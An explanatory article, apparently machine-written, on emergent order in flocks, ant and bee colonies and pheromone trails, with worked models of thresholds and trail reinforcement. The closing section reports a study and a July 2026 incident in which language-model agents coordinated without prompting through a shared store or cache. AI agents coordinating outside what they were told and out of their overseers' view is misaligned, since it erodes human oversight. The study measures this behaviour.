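# Emergent collective behaviour in large groups of simple autonomous agents, and the limits of controlling it from outside

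## What a self-organised collective is, and what it means to control one

A self-organised collective is a group whose joint behaviour has an order that no leader imposes and no member plans. Ant colonies, honeybee swarms, flocks of birds and some groups of robots are examples. An ant colony divides its workers between brood care, defence and building, although nobody assigns them. Biologists study how such order arises, and engineers try to produce it on purpose, partly because a group without a leader keeps working when some of its members fail. The lack of a leader also makes it awkward to change what the group is doing, because no member can be given orders for the rest.

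An *agent* is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them by itself, such as an insect, a robot or a program. A *collective* is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, considered as one system.

Biologists long disagreed about what holds an insect colony together. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony is an organism, though he admitted he could not explain how. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if alone and that "collective" work is only many separate efforts side by side. As Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation between these views in 1959, based on how termites rebuild their nests. A termite responds to the half-built structure in front of it and, by adding to it, changes what the next termite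 will respond to. Grassé coined the term stigmergy for this coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared environment.

In 1989 Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang used the phrase "swarm intelligence" for systems of unintelligent robots that achieve something together. Martinoli, in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, also credits their colleague Suzanne Hackwood, and describes how a 1999 book broadened the phrase to cover any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by insect colonies.

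### Three rules and a flock

The example that most people in the field learn first dates from 1987, two years before Beni and Wang's phrase. Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path by hand. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, described simulated birds, which he called "boids", that steer themselves by three local rules. A *local rule* is what an agent does given only what it can sense nearby or remember. Under their present names, the rules are:

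1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: match the speed and heading of your neighbours.
3. Cohesion: steer towards the centre of your neighbours.

A boid's neighbours are the other boids inside a sphere around it, and the nearer ones count for more. Each rule produces a request for acceleration, and the boid has to combine these requests. Reynolds first took a weighted average. That worked in open air, but requests in opposite directions cancelled out, and a boid could fly straight into an obstacle. So he ranked the requests instead. Suppose a boid can accelerate by at most 1 unit, and the requests are 0.7 for separation, 0.5 for alignment and 0.4 for cohesion. The boid uses 0.7 for separation and the remaining 0.3 for alignment, leaving nothing for cohesion until the danger of a collision has passed.

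Boids that start near one another soon fly in about the same direction at about the same speed, and they turn together, although no rule specifies that direction. Small flocks join to make larger ones. A large flock can split to pass an obstacle on both sides, since a boid that still has close neighbours stays with them whatever the rest of the flock does. Boids that start out too crowded burst outward, in what Reynolds called a "flash expansion". The flock also keeps an edge, although the rules define neither an edge nor a flock. A boid deep inside the flock has neighbours on every side, so their centre lies roughly where the boid already is and cohesion hardly moves it. A boid at the edge has all its neighbours on one side, so cohesion turns it inward.

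These are *emergent properties*, meaning properties of the collective that arise from the agents' interactions and that no local rule states. Some definitions also require surprise. UFZ's *Definition Self-Organisation*, from a German environmental research centre, describes emergent properties as arising "unexpectedly". The computer scientist Jochen Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence* (2005), thinks the concept probably needs neither surprise nor an observer. The flock supports his view, because splitting has been expected since 1987 and is still in none of the rules. Emergent properties also have causes. Reynolds's program is deterministic, so the same starting positions give the same flight every time.

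Realistic flocking depends on each boid responding only to its neighbours. In an earlier version, Reynolds drew every boid towards the centre of the entire flock, and this extra information made them behave less like birds. Widely scattered boids all converged on one point at once, and the flock could not divide around an obstacle because it had a single centre.

*Self-organisation* is the formation of order through interactions among the members, without a plan or a leader imposing it. Fromm distinguishes self-organisation, which concerns whether order comes from inside or outside the system, from emergence, which concerns the step from the members to the whole. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, in a 1997 review of social insects, add that the members' rules must use only local information, with no reference to the overall pattern.

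Not all order in a colony meets that test. In certain termites, the queen gives off a chemical that thins out with distance, and the workers walling her in drop soil where its concentration lies within a certain range. The chemical spreads in a pattern that follows her outline, so the wall does too. Bonabeau and colleagues call this a template. It works with any number of builders and leads to one result, whereas a self-organised pattern may need a minimum number of members and may settle into any of several forms.

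Self-organised patterns grow through *positive feedback*, an effect that strengthens its own cause. If slightly more boids in some part of the sky happen to be flying north than south, alignment turns their neighbours north, which shifts the average heading around them further north. A different start could have produced a flock flying south. *Negative feedback*, an effect that weakens its own cause, limits the growth. The closer cohesion brings two boids, the harder separation pushes them apart, until the flock settles at a steady spacing. In insect colonies, negative feedback often comes from shortage. Bonabeau and colleagues note that recruitment to a food source slows when the colony runs out of free foragers or the source runs out of food.

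### What "simple" means

Writers on swarms usually call the members simple, but even insects are not stupid. The biologist Thomas Seeley counts 17 signals and 34 other cues that a worker honeybee responds to inside the hive. A scout bee that finds a hollow tree spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting the volume of the cavity and the size and height of its entrance. She then advertises the site with a dance, which she adjusts to the site's quality. Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, calls the assumption of dumb members a fundamental flaw in many studies of the subject.

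Seeley argues that central control of a large group requires information from all the members to reach one place, someone there to work out a course of action from it, and instructions to travel back. No insect colony has the communication network for this, and no single insect could process the information if it arrived. The queen bee lays eggs but gives no orders. "Simple" therefore means that each agent, such as a bee, has little information and no picture of the whole group.

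That ignorance can be harmful. Seeley retells the naturalist William Beebe's account of army ants in Guyana that followed one another round a circle some 100 metres across for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion. Each ant was doing what normally keeps it with its column, and none could see that the column had closed on itself.

Basic robots count as simple agents for much the same reason. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, asks that the robots sense and communicate only locally, and that each be incapable of the task alone, or at least inefficient at it. He sets no limit on the complexity of their hardware or software, so even a sophisticated robot can be a simple agent if it meets these conditions.

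*Language-model agents*, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, fit less well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes swarms of many simple agents from systems of a few complex agents that reason about what they do, and most language-model agents look like the complex kind. But they can also be simple in Seeley's sense, well equipped and poorly informed. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control the ants in a standard foraging simulation. The ants had no memory, and the model chose each ant's next action from a description of its immediate surroundings.

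The similarity is limited because an agent with a concept of a flock, unlike a boid, can reason about the whole group, rightly or wrongly, and act on its conclusion. In a second simulation, of flocking, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues left some rules unstated and relied on the model's existing knowledge of flocks.

A rule can also look local even though each agent receives information about the whole group. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) ran Reynolds's rules as prompts to a GPT model. Reynolds's program filters out distant boids before applying any rule, but these prompts listed the other boids and told the model to attend only to those within a certain radius. The language-model boids were worse than ordinary boids at staying together and keeping their distance, and they took about 300 times as long to compute. Each trial had only three boids, which is hardly a flock,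 and lasted five time steps, so the experiment mostly measured whether a 2025 model could follow the rules.

A language-model agent counts as "simple" only while it sees a small part of what the group is doing. If it is given a summary of everyone's activity, it is no longer simple in this sense, though emergence may still occur. Fromm's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, in which people with slight preferences about who lives next door can end up segregating an entire community. Separate evidence is needed to show how large groups of language-model agents behave in practice.

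### Three questions, and who has to answer them

Han, Li and Guo (2010), in *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, sort research on collectives by the question it tries to answer:

- What does a given set of rules produce?
- Which rules produce a wanted result?
- How can anyone change the result when the rules are already fixed?

Running the program and watching can be enough to find out what a set of boid rules produces. Finding rules that produce a desired flight is harder, because no single rule specifies the flight. Reynolds enjoyed the unexpected results until deadlines approached, and he reports spending a lot of time on flocks that did not move as he intended. The computer scientist Pattie Maes posed the general problem in 1994, and Fromm still listed it as open in 2005.

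The *designer* chooses the agents' rules before the collective runs. Şahin in effect defines swarm robotics by the designer's problem, which is how to design many relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions.

The *operator* is whoever tries to direct or stop the collective while it runs, and cannot change the rules its agents follow. Han and colleagues give the example of birds flocking at an airport. Nobody can reprogram the birds or broadcast an order to turn west, so the operator has to work through the responses the birds already have.

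One person can be both designer and operator. Reynolds wanted his flocks to enter and leave the screen on cue, so he added a "migratory urge", a further rule that steers each boid towards a target, and let the animation script move the target during the flight. He could steer the flock as operator only because he had written this rule as designer. Wild birds have no such input, but robots often do. Şahin allows a swarm to have a global channel for loading a common program onto every robot, provided that the robots do not use it to coordinate. An operator with access to that channel can replace the robots' rules, but then faces the designer's problem with the swarm already in motion.

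### Four senses of control

Controlling a flock can mean being able to stop it, keep it within bounds, move it to a chosen state, or change what it pursues. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who can only move the migratory target can lead Reynolds's flock around the screen but cannot make it fly in looser formation, and being able to switch off the program does not let anyone steer the flock.

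*Stopping* is the least demanding of the four for a program on one computer. It is harder for separate bodies because of their robustness, the quality engineers most admire in swarms. A flock that loses one boid, or ten, closes up and flies on, because none of them was leading. Şahin illustrates this robustness with the difficulty of getting rid of ants in a kitchen. To stop a swarm, an operator has to reach every member, or enough of them that the rest can no longer sustain the behaviour.

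*Keeping a collective within bounds* means preventing certain outcomes and leaving the rest open, such as letting birds go anywhere but the runway. *Moving it to a chosen state* is harder, because the operator has to pick one outcome and bring it about. Han and colleagues' list of possible tasks for a flock includes both kinds. Keeping the group connected and steering it clear of an object belong to the first kind, while turning it to a given heading and leading it to a destination belong to the second. The list also includes dissolving the group, which ends the flock even though every bird keeps flying.

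*Changing what a collective pursues* means changing where it goes when nobody is pushing it. If an operator pushes two neighbouring boids a little further apart and lets go, they drift back to their old spacing, where separation and cohesion balance. The push changes only their positions. If the operator instead strengthens separation in every boid, the flock settles at a wider spacing and returns to it after each disturbance. This spacing is a modest example of a collective goal, a state that a collective reaches or restores from many starting points, whether or not any member represents it. While the operator is still pushing, a flock being held apart can look exactly like one that now settles at a wider spacing. The operator can tell which it is by letting go and seeing whether the flock returns to its old spacing.

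## How division of labour arises when nobody assigns tasks

An ant colony has to feed its larvae, fetch food and carry out its waste on the same day, and no ant knows how many others are doing each job. The colony has a *division of labour* if its workers consistently differ in how much of each task they do. The best-known explanation assumes that neglected work becomes harder to ignore and some workers respond to it sooner than others. Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, compare this to housework. Whoever minds a small pile of dirty dishes does most of the washing-up, so the others rarely see a pile big enough to bother them.

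### Thresholds and demand

Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1996. Each task gives off a *stimulus* of strength s, such as the hunger signals of larvae or the heat of the nest. Each worker has a *response threshold* θ for the task, which is the strength of stimulus at which she is as likely as not to take it up. Liang and Cai (2026), in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, write the probability that she takes it up as

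T(s) = sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ)

When s equals θ, the fraction is one half whatever the exponent n. A larger n makes the probability rise more steeply around that point, and when n is very large, the probability jumps there from near zero to near one.

When n = 2 and s = 10, a worker with a threshold of 5 acts with probability 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and a worker with a threshold of 20 acts with probability 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. Nobody has assigned either of them a task, but at this level of demand the first does four times as much of the work.

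The stimulus also changes, because it grows while larvae wait and shrinks when workers feed them:

s(t+1) = s(t) + δ − α·N_act/N

Here δ is how much demand grows in each time step, N_act is the number of workers doing the task, N is the size of the colony, and α measures how effective their work is. Dividing by N builds in the assumption that a colony half the size has half the brood to look after.

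Suppose a colony has 100 workers, 50 with each threshold, and that δ is 1 and α is 2. Each worker decides afresh at every step. At s = 10, about 40 of the sensitive workers and 10 of the others are feeding larvae. With half the colony at work, the stimulus falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly what δ adds, so it stays at 10. If all 50 sensitive workers are removed, only about 10 of the remaining 50 respond, and they lower the stimulus by 0.4 while δ raises it by 1. The larvae get hungrier until s reaches 20, where each remaining worker acts with probability 400/(400 + 400) = 0.5. Half the colony is then at work again, and 20 becomes the stimulus's new set point, the value to which it returns after a disturbance. The remaining workers' thresholds have not changed, and they work more only because the larvae are hungrier.

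The colony cannot adjust in this way if demand does not shrink with it. If the 50 survivors had to feed as much brood as the original 100 did, the stimulus would hold steady only if all of them worked all the time. The formula always gives a probability of working below 1, so the larvae would get hungrier without limit.

In both steady states of the example, half the colony was working. This follows from the second equation, in which the stimulus stops changing when N_act/N equals δ/α, a ratio that does not include θ. Duarte and colleagues derive the same result for their version of the model. Demand and efficiency determine how many workers a task occupies, and thresholds determine which workers do it and the level at which the stimulus settles. Making every worker more sensitive would leave the larvae less hungry, but it would not increase the number of workers feeding them in the long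 run.

The spread of thresholds also affects how finely a colony can adjust its response. *Ants in a Labyrinth* (Richardson, Christensen and colleagues, 2011) considers a colony in which thresholds work as switches, with half the ants having a low threshold and half a high one. Such a colony can send only none, half or all of its workers. With a continuous spread of thresholds, it can match the response to the need. In a warming beehive, for example, the most heat-sensitive bees start fanning first and often cool the hive before the others react, so a sensitive minority does most of the work.

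Liang and Cai, whose main interest is tax policy, use the model because its first equation also gives the share of adults who take a job, if the private cost of working follows a log-logistic distribution across people. Each adult has an exact cut-off, and a smooth curve appears only when their decisions are added up. An ant colony could produce the same curve from identical workers acting partly by chance or from workers with exact but different thresholds. Counting how many ants respond cannot distinguish the two, so biologists have to follow individual ants.

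### How identical workers can become specialists

A model with fixed thresholds does not explain why workers differ. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), showed how the differences could develop. In their model, a worker's threshold for a task falls at a rate ξ while she does the task, which makes her readier to do it again, and rises at a rate φ while she does not.

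The simulation had five workers and two tasks. Every threshold started at 500, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, with ξ set to 10 and φ to 1. With these values, a worker's threshold for a task falls if she spends more than one eleventh of her time on it, about 9 per cent, and rises if she spends less. All five workers started at 10 per cent on each task, just above that level, and small random differences in what they encountered were enough to separate them. Three ended up spending about 55 per cent of their time on the first task and 5 per cent on the second. The other two spent about 80 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the first.

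Positive feedback drives this separation, and negative feedback through the stimulus keeps all five workers from choosing the same task. Once three are working on a task, its stimulus seldom gets strong enough to draw in the others. The share of the colony's time spent on each task still stays close to δ/α, which is one third for the chosen values. Each task received 35 per cent, equivalent to 1.75 workers.

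Specialisation depends on how fast workers forget. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated a colony of 100 workers, varying the forgetting rate φ while keeping the sum of the learning and forgetting rates at 11. Every worker became a specialist when φ was below 0.4, and none did when it was above 2. Between those values, the colony divided into specialists and non-specialists.

Reinforcement has some experimental support. Liang and Cai cite work by Ravary and colleagues on the ant *Cerapachys biroi*, in which individual experience alone produced a lasting division of labour among otherwise identical workers. If reinforcement is at work, a colony whose specialists leave for long enough should not go back to its old arrangement when they return, because their replacements will have become specialists by then.

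### Small colonies of clones

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*), has become the main test animal for these models. It has no queens, and every worker lays eggs that grow into clones of herself, so experimenters can assemble colonies of ants with the same genes and age. Yuko Ulrich, then at Rockefeller University, and four colleagues did this for *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018). They marked each ant with paint and used 32 cameras to follow 112 colonies of one to 16 ants for roughly 40 days, according to Inside Science's *Ant Experiment May Show the Origins of the Insects’ Teamwork* (2018).

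In colonies as small as six ants, some tended to stay with the brood and others to go out. In larger colonies, the ants specialised more, and their larvae survived better and grew faster.

The researchers' model suggested that the larger colonies did better mostly because of their size, although the researchers had first assumed that division of labour was the reason. Princeton University's *Ant-y social* (2018) explains that with more ants, there is nearly always one available to do a job. As a rough illustration, suppose each ant spends a fifth of her time foraging, independently of the rest. Nobody would be foraging 80 per cent of the time with one ant, 26 per cent with six and about 3 per cent with 16. In the model, this steadier work also kept hunger steadier. The team could not measure hunger in real colonies, but the tracking data confirmed that larger colonies left tasks undone less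 often.

The model was the ordinary one with fixed thresholds. Ulrich recalls in *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* that both the experimenters and the modellers had expected to need social interactions to explain the results. They planned to build a model with interactions and use the threshold model as a baseline, but the baseline already reproduced the results. The data therefore gave no reason to add interactions, though the ants may still have responded to one another.

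### What thresholds could not explain

Fixed thresholds explained division of labour less well when a colony contained different types of ants. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) set up 120 colonies of 8 or 16 raider ants, each with either one type of ant or an equal mix of two. Depending on the experiment, the types differed in genes (clonal line A or B), age (about one month or three months) or body form (regular workers or "intercastes", which are larger and have more egg-producing tubes).

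Researchers photographed each colony about every 400 seconds and calculated how widely each ant ranged around her average position. An ant that nurses larvae stays near the nest and scores low, whereas a forager scores high.

If two types of ant differ only in their average thresholds, the model makes these predictions:

- Pure colonies of either type do the same amount of work, because δ/α does not depend on thresholds.
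- In mixed colonies the types behave differently, because the more sensitive type gets to the work first.
- Mixed colonies have a stronger division of labour than pure ones.

The real colonies contradicted all three predictions, though not in every experiment. Line B ants ranged more widely than line A ants in pure colonies, but the two lines behaved more alike when the team mixed them. Mixing old and young ants had no detectable effect on either group's average behaviour. Only regular workers and intercastes diverged as predicted, with the intercastes staying closer to the nest. Mixed colonies had a stronger division of labour in the age and body-form experiments, but not consistently in the genetic ones.

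Ulrich and colleagues could account for all of this after extending the model to give each type of ant its own efficiency (α) and to let larvae of different lines demand different amounts of care, which changes δ.

When ants that differ only in efficiency are mixed, the amounts they work converge. Suppose δ is 1 and two types of ant have the same thresholds but efficiencies of 4 and 2. A pure colony of the efficient type needs a quarter of its workers on the task at any time, and a pure colony of the other type needs half. In an equal mix, both types respond equally because they face the same stimulus with the same thresholds. Their average efficiency is 3, so a third of each type works. The efficient ants therefore work more than they did in a pure colony and the inefficient ones work less, although no ant copies or instructs another.

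Differences in threshold make the two types behave less alike, so the outcome depends on whether threshold or efficiency has the stronger effect. In the expanded model, efficiency has the stronger effect for genetic lines and threshold for body form, while for age the two roughly cancel. When the larvae came from line A, mixing the lines changed the behaviour of A workers more than that of B workers, but there was no such imbalance with larvae from line B. The model produces this imbalance if larval demand is so high that the less efficient type could not meet it alone.

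This change to the model is plausible but unproven, because Ulrich and colleagues tracked where the ants went but did not measure how efficiently each type worked or how much care the larvae demanded. Ading more adjustable parameters also makes a model easier to fit to the data, although this one produces the patterns over large regions of the possible parameter values.

Measuring thresholds more directly requires a stimulus the experimenter controls. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, put a dead ant of another species into 36 colonies of four or eight raider ants, three times at hourly intervals. All the raider ants were clones aged 77 days. In a single trial, one ant could meet the intruder 14 times without trying to sting it, while another tried in 13 of her 18 encounters. The researchers measured stinging attempts per encounter to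 separate an ant's readiness to sting from how often she happened to meet the intruder.

Ants that stung readily in the second trial tended to do so in the third, with a correlation of 0.41 in colonies of four and 0.46 in colonies of eight. The correlations between the first and second trials were weaker, and the one for colonies of four could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues think the ants probably differed in their response thresholds. However, the evidence covers only a few hours, and defence is not divided this way in every species. *Colony defence in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* (2025) found little sign of a strong division of labour when a colony was disturbed, since all the bees responded with the same four core behaviours.

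### Contacts, places and ages

In the threshold model, workers respond to the need for a task. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (Gordon, 2015) describes a different way that harvester ants regulate foraging. When two ants meet, they touch antennae, and each can tell what sort of ant the other is by smelling the chemicals on its body. An ant waiting to leave the nest responds to how often she meets foragers returning with food. Foragers search until they find a seed, so when food is plentiful they return sooner, the waiting ants meet them more often, and more ants leave to forage. The colony therefore adjusts its foraging to the food supply without any ant surveying how much food there is.

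One could treat the meeting rate as a stimulus and give each ant a threshold for it, but the feedback would have the opposite sign. When ants feed larvae, the larvae become less hungry, which discourages further feeding, whereas a successful foraging trip encourages more foraging.

Position in the nest matters as well, because an ant can respond only to work she comes across. Richardson and colleagues simulated 20 ants and 500 larvae in a ring-shaped nest too narrow for the ants to pass one another. Each ant could sense only the larva under her and the one on each side. The ants started at random places and sorted themselves into about five clusters. Those with high thresholds stayed in the clusters, while those with low thresholds moved back and forth between them and reached most of the needy larvae first. Small differences in sensitivity therefore led to large differences in how much work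 each ant did. Duarte and colleagues mention an earlier model in which the locations of several tasks produced short-term specialists without any thresholds.

The oldest account is that age determines a worker's job. Honeybees work inside the hive first and forage later, and a forager's brain differs from that of a newly emerged bee. At least part of this difference may come from doing the work, since Theraulaz and colleagues point to an experiment in which bees forced to forage early developed brains like those of normal, older foragers.

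Genetic studies face the same problem of cause and effect. *System-level reorganization of gene networks underlies the nurse-to-forager transition in honeybees* (2026) found that coordination among genes differs systematically between nurses and foragers, but its data could not show whether gene activity changes the behaviour or the reverse. *Amfor-Mediated cGMP-PKG Signaling and Transcriptomic Divergence Underlying Division of Labor* (2026) reported that bees collecting water respond more strongly to sugar than nectar foragers or guards do, and linked the division of labour to a gene called *for*. Here too, the researchers tested bees that already had their jobs.

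### Gordon's objection to the term

Gordon would drop the phrase "division of labour" because she thinks it suggests permanent specialists, for which she finds little evidence, and leads researchers to look for causes inside the individual insect. She compares this to explaining a rush-hour traffic jam by asking each driver about their adrenaline level. She uses the term "task allocation" instead, and prefers to ask why an ant is foraging now rather than what makes it a forager.

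Adam Smith recommended division of labour partly because people improve with practice, but Gordon doubts that this applies to insects. In 11 colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, the more specialised workers were no more efficient, although in one honeybee colony experienced foragers did bring home bigger loads. Body size is not a general explanation for which ants do which tasks, since workers are all of similar size in about 276 of the 326 ant genera. She also argues that colonies withstand losses because workers can take over each other's tasks, rather than because each task has spare specialists.

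Gordon herself found stable roles in older, larger harvester ant colonies, where one group of ants maintains the nest and another forages as long as conditions stay the same from day to day. In younger, smaller colonies, workers often switch between the two jobs. Gordon argues that an ant repeats yesterday's task because her situation hasn't changed. That could also explain much of the consistency among raider ants, since they live in small dishes under constant conditions. It explains less well why clones of the same age differ in how often they sting the same intruder when they meet it. "Division of labour" is still a useful description of who does what in a colony, as long as it isn't taken to mean that workers are permanent specialists.

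### Where the differences come from

If colonies depend on differences in threshold between workers, natural selection should maintain those differences. Duarte and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 colonies of 100 workers each over 40,000 generations. Workers inherited their thresholds for two tasks, and colonies that got more done left more offspring. The ideal was to do three times as much of one task as of the other.

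The thresholds started at 10 and fell to about zero within 4,000 generations. Workers with a threshold of zero are always busy, which maximised the total work. But they choose tasks at random, so specialisation disappeared. The colonies also split their work evenly instead of three to one, because both tasks had the same δ and α, and no change in thresholds could alter the balance once the stimuli had settled.

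Duarte and colleagues then made the penalty for a wrong split of work very severe. Thresholds for the less important task separated into one group near 10 and another near 25, and the split of work moved towards the ideal without reaching it, but only about a third of the colonies became highly specialised. Specialisation brought little benefit in these simulations because practice did not make workers more efficient and switching tasks took no time. The threshold model explains well how workers that differ behave together, but it does not explain why evolution would keep them different. The environment may be part of the reason. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (2025) describes simulations by Ito and Higginson in which specialisation could evolve in unchanging environments.

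Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, suggest that a worker responds early to a problem because she is especially vulnerable to it physically. A bee that suffers at a slightly raised temperature has a reason to start fanning before the rest, and her fanning protects the hive. Workers that are vulnerable to different things would take up different tasks.

To test this, Herman and colleagues blew hot air into two beehives until bees at the entrance began to fan. They collected 42 fanners and 41 nearby bees that were not fanning, and a day later placed each bee in a tube in water at 48 °C. The fanners died sooner. The researchers call the result preliminary because they had only two colonies and knew the ages of only a few bees. They also cannot fully rule out that fanning itself had weakened the fanners.

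## How traces left in the environment coordinate work

When an ant feeds a larva, she leaves less work for the next ant, while a termite that drops soil on a growing pillar makes it bigger, which attracts more soil. Grassé called this kind of coordination stigmergy. One worker changes what the next one encounters, and the two never have to meet. According to Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella's *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, stigmergy differs from other communication in two ways. The information is a physical change to the surroundings, and only an agent at or near the changed place can pick it up.

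### Pillars and fading trails

Termites build with soil pellets that they impregnate with a pheromone, a chemical that other termites respond to. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, divide the rebuilding of a nest into two phases. In the first, termites drop pellets at random. The second begins when a deposit happens to reach a critical size. The pheromone spreading from it attracts termites carrying more pellets, which add more pheromone, and the deposit grows into a pillar. The pillar's location is therefore a matter of chance.

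The pheromone also fades, and this negative feedback limits the growth. If there are too few termites, the smell of a deposit disappears before another termite passes, so pillars appear only above a critical density.

The same balance between adding and fading is easy to calculate in Ant System, a program from the 1990s that looks for short round trips through a set of cities. Simulated ants mark the routes they take with an artificial trail, and shorter trips earn more of it. The amount of trail τ on each stretch of road changes from one round to the next like this:

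τ(t+1) = (1 − ρ)·τ(t) + Δτ(t)

Here ρ is the fraction of the trail that evaporates in each round, and Δτ is the amount the ants add. If ρ is 0.5 and the ants add 10 units every round, the trail levels off at 20, where evaporation also removes 10. If the ants stop coming, it falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The evaporation rate therefore determines both how strong a busy trail can become and how long an abandoned one lasts.

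### A bridge with two branches

Argentine ants mark the ground with pheromone as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail when a path divides. In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990) connected a colony to a food source by a bridge with two branches of equal length. Neither branch had pheromone at first, so the ants used both equally. After a short period of fluctuation, most ants used the same branch.

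The model that fits this behaviour makes each ant's choice depend on how many ants have already crossed each branch. If A ants have used the first branch and B ants the second, the probability that the next ant takes the first is

P_A = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The constant k acts like a number of imaginary crossings added to each branch before any ant has walked on it, so the first few ants have little influence when k is large. The exponent n determines how strongly the ants respond to a difference between the trails. Simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n was about 2.

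With these values, a single crossing of branch A raises the probability that the next ant takes it from 0.5 to only 0.52. After 30 crossings of A and 20 of B, the probability is 50²/(50² + 40²) = 2500/4100, or 0.61. This is barely above A's 60 per cent share of past traffic, because k is still similar in size to the crossing counts. After 300 crossings of A and 200 of B, A's share of past traffic is still 60 per cent, but the probability is now 0.68, so its share grows.

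If the ants always divided in the proportions the formula gives, starting from 30 crossings on branch A and 20 on branch B, the probability of taking A would reach 0.76 after 200 total crossings, 0.90 after 500 and 0.97 after 1,000. Real ants choose partly by chance, and at the start four in ten still take B, so B can overtake A. By 1,000 crossings that is very unlikely, and the colony is locked in to A even though A is no better than B.

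This depends on the exponent. If n were 1, the next ant would take A with probability 50/90, or 0.56, and that probability would on average stay the same however many ants followed. An early lead would last without tending to grow.

### When one branch is shorter

When the branches differ in length, the same feedback usually leads the ants to the shorter one. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reported this result. Ants that happen to take the short branch both ways get home first, so when the next foragers set out, the short branch has more pheromone and more of them take it. This happens because of the difference in travelling time, without any ant comparing the two branches. The outcome depends less on chance than it does on a bridge with equal branches, where it depends on the first few choices.

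Ants settle on the shorter branch only if both branches are open from the start. In 18 trials that Dorigo and colleagues describe, the ants had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes. The researchers then opened a branch half as long, and the colonies stayed on the long one.

Under the choice function, if 200 ants have crossed the long branch before the short one opens, the next ant takes the short branch with probability 20²/(20² + 220²), or about 0.008. On average, about 120 more ants mark the long branch for each ant that tries the short one. That ant gets home sooner, but its trail has almost no effect on which branch later ants choose.

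The choice function leaves out evaporation, on the assumption that little pheromone is lost during an experiment of about an hour. Moderate evaporation does not solve the problem even over longer periods, because it weakens both trails in the same proportion while the ants renew only one of them.

Fast evaporation would stop the colony from getting stuck on a branch, but it would also stop it from settling on one. Suppose evaporation keeps the total trail on two equal branches at the amount laid in T crossings, and one branch leads by a small amount d. With n = 2, the next ant takes the leading branch with a probability of about ½ + d/(2k + T). At that rate, the ants sustain a lead of 2dT/(2k + T), which is greater than d only if T is greater than 2k. With k = 20, any lead shrinks to nothing if the total trail stays below 40 crossings' worth.

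In Ant System, simulated ants prefer nearby cities as well as strong trails, and the weight given to each is adjustable. Evaporation removes the effect of the first rounds, when the ants choose more or less at random. Without the preference for nearby cities, however, all the ants end up repeating one mediocre tour.

### Army ants on a closed trail

The army ants that William Beebe saw circling to exhaustion, a pattern called a mill, were following one another's trail in the same way. Each ant walks where the pheromone is strongest and adds more. Once the column closes into a loop, every lap renews the trail, so evaporation cannot clear it while the ants keep walking. Unmarked ground outside the loop attracts them about as little as a newly opened branch on the bridge.

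A colony stuck on the long branch still gets its food, but more slowly, whereas ants circling in a mill get none. A trail by itself shows only that ants have walked there, not whether they found anything. Some ant species partly make up for this by laying more pheromone on trails to richer food, but nothing comparable weakens the trail in a mill.

### Four language-model agents and one store

Software agents can also leave traces, in files, caches and databases. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would coordinate through a store that nobody had told them was shared. The study was a response to an incident in July 2026 in which agents at OpenAI organised themselves through a shared software cache.

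Each run had four agents using the same model. Two of them each held half of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which makes 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which makes 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had short problems they could solve alone.

Each agent had at most 20 steps. At each step, it could list the names of the entries in the store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as a place to keep intermediate work and did not mention other agents. It also included an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The entries did not show who had written them.

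In this run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the agents. All four listed the store, found it empty and saved their own results. The paired agents used the names C_A and C_B, which appeared in their tasks. When they listed the store again, each saw the other's entry, read it and submitted 1,326.

One of the other two agents read an entry that its neighbour had saved under the same name as its own entry, noted that the value was wrong for its problem, and submitted its own answer. An ant at a fork cannot check a trail this way, and the paired agents couldn't check each other's results either, because neither had the number the other's result was based on.

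The nine models tested differed greatly in how often at least one agent read another's entry. This happened in all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, in 2 of 50 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and in none of 100 with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The main reason was that some models rarely wrote anything down. The paired Gemini agents never saved a result in those 100 runs, so there was nothing to find. When a listing did show another agent's entry, an agent nearly always read it, in 493 of 501 runs across all the models.

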